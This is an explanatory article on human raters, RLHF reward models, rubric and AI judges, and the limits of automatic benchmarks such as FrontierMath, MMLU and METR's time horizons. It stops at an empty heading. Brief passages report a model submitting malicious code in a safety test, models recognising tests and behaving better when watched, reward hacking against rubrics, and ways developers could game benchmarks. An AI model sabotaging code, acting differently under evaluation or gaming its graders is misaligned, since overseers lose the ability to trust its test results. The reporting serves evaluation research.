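# Human evaluation of frontier AI models: paid raters, demographic differences and the limits of automatic benchmarks

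## Where human judgement enters the training and testing of AI models

Human evaluation of AI models means asking people to compare, grade or correct what a model produces. During training, developers use these judgements to push a model towards output that people approve of. During testing, they use them to help decide whether a new model is better than the old one or a rival's, and whether it is safe to release. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further, in a stage known as post-training, to behave as assistants. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time.

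Raters are the people, paid or unpaid, who judge a model's output. Companies also call them annotators, labellers or crowd workers. Each thing they judge, such as a question with two answers, is called an item. Raters are slow, cost money and disagree with each other, but they can judge things that no simple program can, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Much of what people ask of these models is closer to writing that letter than to doing a sum, which a program can check.

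### One rating, from click to training signal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes two answers. Answer A describes sunlight bouncing around in the air, while answer B is more exact and uses the word "wavelength". A rater reads both and chooses A. This is a pairwise comparison, and its record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but usually not the rater's reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such records as ground truth, since raters work under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable raters may disagree, and some will reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

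One click teaches a model next to nothing. Developers therefore collect thousands of them and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It is usually a language model with a different last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number instead of a next word. What connects those numbers to the clicks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning wins and losses into strengths:

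P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two competitors. Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. (The same formula can rank whole AI models, with one strength per model instead of one per answer.) In training, the strengths are the reward model's scores, r, and the developer adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible across all the recorded comparisons:

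loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the first formula, σ is the function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so A's predicted chance of winning is 73%. The rater picked A, so the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been −log 0.27, about 1.31. Equal scores would have given a loss of 0.69 whichever one the rater picked.

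Each comparison then nudges the two scores apart or together. The size of the nudge is one minus the probability that the reward model had assigned to the rater's actual choice, so surprising choices count for more. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the nudge is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. The nudges cancel out at this gap when 73 raters in 100 choose A and 27 choose B, which is how the share of votes sets the distance between the scores. One mistaken vote for B undoes nearly three votes for A at a gap of 1, and about twenty at a gap of 3.

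Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent, which real raters' preferences may not be. If people prefer A to B and B to C, the formula implies that they prefer A to C, because A's score must then be higher than C's.

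The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater sees these answers, which makes the method attractive but also risky, because the reward model was trained only on the sort of answer that raters saw and its scores for unfamiliar answers are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the model becomes much more likely to write a given text than it was at the start. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the same raters' choices between pairs of answers, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains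 in its summary of the field.

### InstructGPT

Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI.

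The contractors wrote good answers themselves for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers for 33,000. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a rater who puts K answers in order compares K(K−1)/2 pairs. K ranged from 4 to 9, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team therefore kept the pairs from each ranking together. The reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

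Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT's additional training drew on the work of about 40 people. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data used in the original training.

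The raters who evaluated InstructGPT had also produced its training data, so their preference for it might not extend to other people. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This was a useful but narrow check, since the second group came from the same two vendors. The training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model predicted the choices of raters whose data it had been trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6% accuracy. It therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have, and both predictions were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

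InstructGPT followed what its paper calls "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and the researchers. The researchers contributed by writing the instructions, commenting on examples and talking informally with the raters. Under those instructions, raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The raters had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted.

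Adding more raters does not solve this problem. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer formal answers and 40 prefer blunt ones, the reward model will score formal answers higher, and a language model trained to maximise that score will be formal with everybody. If the proportions were reversed, it would be blunt with everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons produce a single score, which reflects whom the developer sampled and how the loss function combines their votes, rather than a neutral "human preference".

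### Scores that no rater gives

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, but it works the same way wherever the score comes from. This explains much of the change since 2022. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses human feedback alongside two newer sources of scores, automatic checks and rubrics.

Automatic checks suit work with a right answer. A program can compare the final result of a maths problem with the known solution, run tests on code, or check every step of a formal proof, so no rater has to look at the answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training with such checks highly effective in mathematics and coding. People still decide what to reward besides correctness, such as brevity or a consistent style, and by how much.

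Most requests have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt. Later papers tend to cite *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) for the idea. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give points for telling the user to call an ambulance and take points away for a wrong dose. A language model acting as an AI judge checks each criterion, and a program adds up the points. An expert writes the list once, and it can then be used to grade any number of answers, so a mistake in the list can affect many grades.

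AI models have also done some of the judging from the start. An AI model can supply preference labels in place of a person without changing the arithmetic of the reward model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) went further and let the model under training grade its own answers against the rubrics of HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations. The paper reports better performance on hard tasks at lower cost. It also suggests that rubrics written by language models might one day match or surpass those curated by experts, but this is a hope for future work, and the experiments covered only medicine.

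Some evidence suggests that rubrics leave out things people would care about. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a model against one AI judge, then evaluated it with a stronger panel of three frontier models. The judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they did not. Even with stronger graders, doing better on the rubric did not mean writing a better answer overall. Because these graders were also AI models, the experiment cannot settle which version people would have preferred.

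### Where people still enter in 2026

Human raters still choose between pairs of model answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a long document called a system card with each major release, describing how it trained and tested the model. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make a model misbehave. The June card for the previous generation has the same sentence. Neither statement includes a headcount or indicates how much the preference data still contributes relative to automatic checks and rubrics.

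Automatic rewards have plainly not replaced human workers at OpenAI. The company has thousands of contractors improving its models, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) puts the number its agencies manage at more than 10,000. InstructGPT had 40 raters, but it was a single research project, so the comparison is loose.

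Developers use experts where a wrong verdict would be dangerous. For the June card, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could help someone plan a biological or chemical attack. In one trial, five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, worked on a catastrophic scenario. In another, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Outside specialists graded the results against a rubric. The samples were very small, and with three people in the comparison group, one strong chemist could change the result. In the same card, 57 participants from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology set the human standard on a task of designing RNA sequences. That evaluation was automated, so nobody had to judge the model's designs by eye.

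Much of the remaining testing does not use human raters. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, in which another Claude model grades the answers. To test honesty, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions. In the tests on election misuse, an AI model plays the user, and human judgement enters through its instructions, which policy experts wrote. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological ability, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

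AI judges also need checking, usually by comparing their verdicts with recorded preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) builds this comparison into training. One model writes a rubric, a second uses it to choose between two answers, and both earn a reward when the choice matches the recorded preference. If the people whose preferences were recorded favoured long answers, a judge that matches them perfectly will favour long answers too.

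### Three versions of the bottleneck claim

Some companies argue that human judgement is now the bottleneck for frontier AI. One of them, Prolific, sells universities and AI developers access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Its *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026), presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, argued that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

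In *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, Bhatia (2026) reports that Prolific surveyed more than 320 AI practitioners and kept the 121 who had hands-on involvement with AI systems. About half of these were engineers or researchers. When asked for their biggest bottleneck in advancing safety and alignment work (alignment is the effort to make models do what people intend), 30% named the limitations of human feedback, 24% evaluation challenges, 22% gaps in theory, and 15% compute and other resources.

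This is weaker support than the title suggests. If all 121 answered, 30% is about 36 people and 24% is about 29, and a lead of seven people could easily be luck. The lead over compute is less likely to be luck, but the question was about safety and alignment work, while the title is about AI development as a whole. Bhatia does not explain how Prolific found the respondents or how many of them work at a frontier developer. The most common answer also combined "quality, scalability, and consistency", which are separate problems with different solutions.

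One version of the claim is that there are too few suitable people. The total number of people is clearly not the problem. In an interview by Asplund, *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White said Prolific had an active pool of about 200,000 people and gave its waiting list as over 1 million in one answer and 2 million in another. Any shortage must be of particular people, such as cardiologists who can also explain why one reading of a heart trace is better than another. The survey gives this some support, since practitioners ranked finding the right expertise among their top difficulties, but they ranked cost last. Business Reporter's *AI has a management problem, not a data problem*, which Prolific sponsored and Bhatia wrote, emphasises that only about one in six named cost as a difficulty. Truly scarce experts should be expensive, so either the buyers are rich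 enough not to mind or scarcity is not the main problem.

In the reliability version, there are enough people, but their ratings are too noisy or too biased to use. Collecting more ratings helps with random noise but not with a shared bias. If one click in ten is a random slip to the wrong button, the pair that splits raters 73 to 27 will instead split them about 68 to 32. The gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.8, but A is still ahead, and more ratings will make that more certain. If instead the raters share a taste for confident or flattering answers, more ratings only reinforce that bias in the reward model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* concludes that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. If this carries over to human ratings, it is reassuring about random slips, but much less so about shared tastes.

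The competence version is the most serious, and holds that models now produce work that people cannot judge. White comes close to this in the interview when he says that models "surpass the knowledge of the experts who trained them". If so, hiring more of the same experts would not help, because people who cannot follow an argument can only guess at its quality, and they may well agree for a bad reason, such as the fluency of the prose. White expects demand to move towards raters with the right personality and cultural understanding. That may make commercial sense, but it leaves open who will check the physics. Automatic checks can replace human judges where such checks exist, as in the RNA task. They do not exist for another exercise in the same June card, in which six PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise new strategies for biological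 resistance. Independent specialists had to decide whether the results matched the work of the best in the world.

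## What automatic benchmarks measure and what they miss

An automatic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software scores. Each task has an answer key or a test, and the model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. FrontierMath, a set of 338 mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, works this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, but it must submit a small Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Once a problem is in the set, though, scoring another model on it takes almost no human time.

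The score is still an estimate. If the 338 problems are a random sample of all problems of that kind, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a 2-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

Benchmarks work best where a machine can check correctness. AI progress has also accelerated most visibly in these areas, partly because the same checks are used as training rewards. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

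FrontierMath's software checks only the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right number still earns the point. A proof assistant checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

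No one had to judge whether each step of the proof was convincing. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof assistant will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, which the proof assistant does more reliably than expert readers. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

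Proof assistants can check very little of what people ask AI models to do. Answer keys are a weaker check, and scores based on them can mislead even when calculated correctly.

### Saturation

A benchmark can separate two models only while at least one of them still fails some of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from astronomy to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, where random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, where the differences may be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

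FrontierMath scores also neared the maximum, and did so faster. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September, as he recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That leaves only 6 points for further improvement, with a margin of error of 2 or 3 points.

Errors in the test also matter more as models improve. A few wrong answers in the key hardly affect the ranking when models solve a tenth of the problems, but once they solve nearly all of them, many of the remaining failures may come from errors in the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review before any new scores. In its June update, Epoch addressed errors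 in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

### Contamination

A model can also do well because it has already seen the answers. The questions and solutions of a public benchmark tend to end up in the web text that developers use for training, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. One way to detect this is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Scores fall significantly on new questions modeled on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, consider this contamination the likely cause. They add that a benchmark can become less informative even when every developer acts in good faith, because developers who keep whichever training methods raise the score end up with methods that suit that particular test.

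A developer could deliberately train a model to do well on a benchmark without much difficulty. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, publishes a chart of how long a software task AI models can complete, and many of its tasks come from a collection called HCAST. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST's documentation describes each task. A developer could buy similar exercises from data vendors such as Scale, Mercor or Surge and add them to its training data. The chart used only 14 tasks in the range of a few hours, so a little targeted training might shift the result. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from an honest effort to make models better at cybersecurity. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* puts almost two thirds of HCAST's tasks at some risk of contamination, and about a third have solutions that could have been in a model's training data. It is harder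 to establish how much this exposure raised any model's score.

The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders cannot check the questions.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are new to the models, its answer key is correct and the best models score well below the maximum. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

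BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, may also measure reasoning ability. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model with a gender bias might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that had saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, their rankings should match each other more closely than they match those of a reasoning benchmark. But rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an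 average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

Desai and colleagues estimated that sharing a format, meaning a way of answering and scoring such as multiple choice, raised the agreement between two benchmarks' rankings more than sharing a subject did. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When they divided formats only by whether the benchmark used an AI judge, the coefficient for sharing a judge-based format was 0.526, and sharing a subject no longer raised agreement. Some of the apparent agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from how they are scored.

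Unexpected correlations between benchmarks don't always mean the benchmarks are flawed. Model rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks match each other about as closely as rankings within each group do, but both may reflect a single general ability, which the analysis did not separate out. Safety benchmarks that share a label often agree only weakly, perhaps because a word like "safety" covers several different qualities. The refusal results were reassuring because they matched a known trade-off. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and better scores on refusal benchmarks went with worse scores on over-refusal benchmarks.

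For somebody choosing a model, the practical trouble is that two tests of the same subject can give opposite advice. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, compared a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism with text-completion questions on the same religion. Some of the best models on the first were nearly the worst on the second. (HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, and the human raters of the HUMAINE study also ranked models differently.)

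### The review of 445 benchmarks

In a review published in November 2025, Bean and colleagues examined how common such weaknesses are. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts reviewed the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

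For each article, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about four things: the phenomenon (the ability or quality being measured), the task, the metric and the claims. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. A second reviewer sorted the responses into a short list of options, and the first checked the result. Two reviewers also independently coded 46 randomly chosen articles. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below partly depend on the reviewers' judgement.

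| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Reuses data from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
| Takes its tasks only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Scores at least partly with an AI judge | 17.1% |
| Scores at least partly with human ratings | 13.0% |
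| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The high share of definitions is only partly reassuring, because 47.8% of them concern contested ideas such as "harmlessness". The result in the last row is the most worrying. Given the margins of error calculated above for FrontierMath, many published leads must be too small to be meaningful, and five papers in six give readers no way to tell which ones.

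AIME is an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Researchers who reuse these questions save themselves the work of writing a test, but the results would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Authors should define the phenomenon they want to measure, avoid measuring other abilities along with it, and choose tasks that represent it. If they reuse a dataset, they should state its weaknesses. They should prepare for contamination, for example by holding some questions back, and use statistics to compare models. They should also analyse the models' errors and argue openly for the test's validity. As part of the statistical advice, authors who use human raters should describe the raters' demographics and try to reduce bias in recruiting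 them.

By these standards, GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but people read too much into it when they treat it as a test of logical reasoning. The sample contains only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests that AI developers build and run themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

Test scenarios often contain signs that they are tests, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI testing and can recognize these signs. This matters little in a mathematics test, because knowing that a problem comes from a benchmark does not solve it. But it can invalidate the result of a safety test, since the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

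After a test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario with other models (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. A count of attacks therefore cannot show whether these models behave better or are better at spotting a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Counting how often models mention a test can miss cases, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

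### The human labour inside a benchmark

Even when software does the scoring, people make most of what it scores against. METR's chart requires an unusual amount of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For each model, it then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the same kind of curve, but with a rival's strength in place of a task's difficulty. People also review runs in which a model may have cheated. One evaluation usually takes at least a week or two.

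When a test like MMLU saturates, scores cluster near the maximum. METR's estimates become less precise instead, because a model that solves nearly all the long tasks leaves too few failures to show where its success rate drops. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's corrected estimate is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR, who recalled a figure of about 14 and a half hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 hours or to 20. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses than measurements. Results also became more sensitive to the analysis. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect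 on older ones. By May METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but people have to complete them first. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take it on. Having two people complete each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one specialist, and cost $160,000 at the $50 minimum. One estimate puts the true cost at more than a million dollars, or over $310 an hour. That seems high for pay alone, but specialists can charge far more than the minimum, and METR would have to pay for failed attempts too. The work also takes months, and models might master the tasks before the benchmark is finished.

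Most occupations have no benchmark to saturate. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 208 of 923 American occupations are covered. Mercor sells expert labour to AI developers, so it profits if they fill the gaps. The US Department of Labor divides the 923 occupations into 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had an AI judge match their prompts to these tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if it has at least one covered task.

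That standard is generous, since one task out of twenty is enough for an occupation to count as covered. By a stricter measure, benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. But Mercor left out saturated benchmarks and capped the number in each job family, both of which lower the count, and it calls the results provisional. The differences between fields are probably more reliable than the totals. Benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. They include much of lawyers' work but hardly any of the work done by legal secretaries and court clerks.

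### What harder tasks and better statistics can repair

Much of this can be fixed. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which noticeably narrowed the intervals for recent models. By November it had added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, well above the level at which METR distrusted its own measurements in May. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

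METR's curve is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend looks solid. The horizons themselves were less certain, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

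None of this makes the tasks more like ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and when graders look at the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's chart with internal data from two AI developers. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times what OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times what Google reported. The projections are extrapolated from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by statistics alone.

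On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them, so human performance no longer marks the top of the scale. METR has also started to test models on open-ended tasks, which are harder to measure because they have no answer key. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR had to ask its own researchers whether these evaluations were any good, and they judged that none were useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results may not last, since models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

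## Language models as substitutes for human raters

Having researchers read every answer, as METR did for its open-ended tasks, is slow and expensive. Developers already use language models as raters instead on a large scale. On some tasks the models' verdicts come close to those of human experts, but on others they are about as accurate as random guessing, and it is hard to predict which tasks those will be.

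### Picking a winner and filling in a checklist

An AI judge that compares two answers works from a single prompt. The prompt contains the user's question, the two answers labelled A and B, and instructions to be impartial, explain the choice briefly and end with a verdict in a fixed format, which a program then reads. Careful developers run the comparison again with the answers swapped and average the two results.

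An AI judge that uses a rubric grades one answer at a time. Suppose a parent writes that their three-week-old baby has a fever. A rubric written by a doctor might give 10 points for telling the parent to get medical help at once, 4 for explaining how to take the baby's temperature, and −8 for suggesting aspirin. If the judge finds that an answer urges immediate help but also recommends aspirin, the answer gets 2 of the 14 available points, or about 14%.

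HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to grade responses against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and its 5,000 conversations come with 48,562 criteria, about ten each, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI found GPT-4.1's grades agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agree with each other. So GPT-4.1 can apply the criteria roughly as well as a physician can, though the comparison doesn't test the criteria themselves. OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which also uses criteria written by physicians but has a stronger grader, GPT-5.4.

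### A year of expert time per model

OpenAI relied on comparisons by experts for GDPval, a test of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked at least two unlabelled pieces of work, including a model's and a human professional's.

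Comparisons took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Unless experts rank several models' work in one sitting, grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

OpenAI built an automatic grader from GPT-5. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if it favored the model's work, 0 if it favored the human's, and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracted the distance between two verdicts from 1. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automatic grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts. A grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50% on this measure. Above that baseline, the automatic grader's agreement with experts was about three quarters as high as experts' agreement with each other.

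Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably, for example when a task required internet access. Agreement between the grader and experts was also highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Current models are much stronger, so their work is probably harder for both the grader and experts to judge.

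Even an imperfect model grader makes some studies possible that would be impractical with human raters. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models on 809 behaviours, such as helping a student to reason towards an answer. It used six simulated conversations for each behaviour and model, 48,540 in total. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person almost two years of full-time work.

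ImpactBench's AI judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.667, or two thirds of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. That is a good result for a judge that has to assess hundreds of different behaviours. However, the judge assessed what a model did in transcripts with simulated users, so the result does not show whether the behaviour would help or harm a real person.

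### Order, length and family

A language model's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), reversing the order of two research proposals changed the probabilities that models gave for each one winning by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the results from both orders cancels a constant bias towards the first answer, but it doesn't make a model with weak preferences a good judge. The models most sensitive to order still tended to do worse than the others after averaging.

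According to earlier research summarised in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, fluent style over accuracy, and their own text. HealthBench Professional counters the preference for length by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 6 points out of 100. This penalty is crude, because some medical questions need a long answer.

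GDPval offers some evidence that model graders favour models from their own developer. Its grader, an OpenAI model, agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, and came closest to the human level of agreement on work by other companies' models. A developer that uses its own model to compare its products with a rival's is likely to have this problem.

The rating scale also affects how closely language models agree with human raters. Li and colleagues asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students and the models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. On open-ended tasks, such as judging a chatbot's conversation, a model's own scores often differed between scales, even after rescaling.

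As a group, the students were very consistent on every scale, and so were the models, but the two groups agreed less with each other. Consistent verdicts from several AI judges are therefore poor evidence that people would judge the same way.

### Nine judges, about two votes

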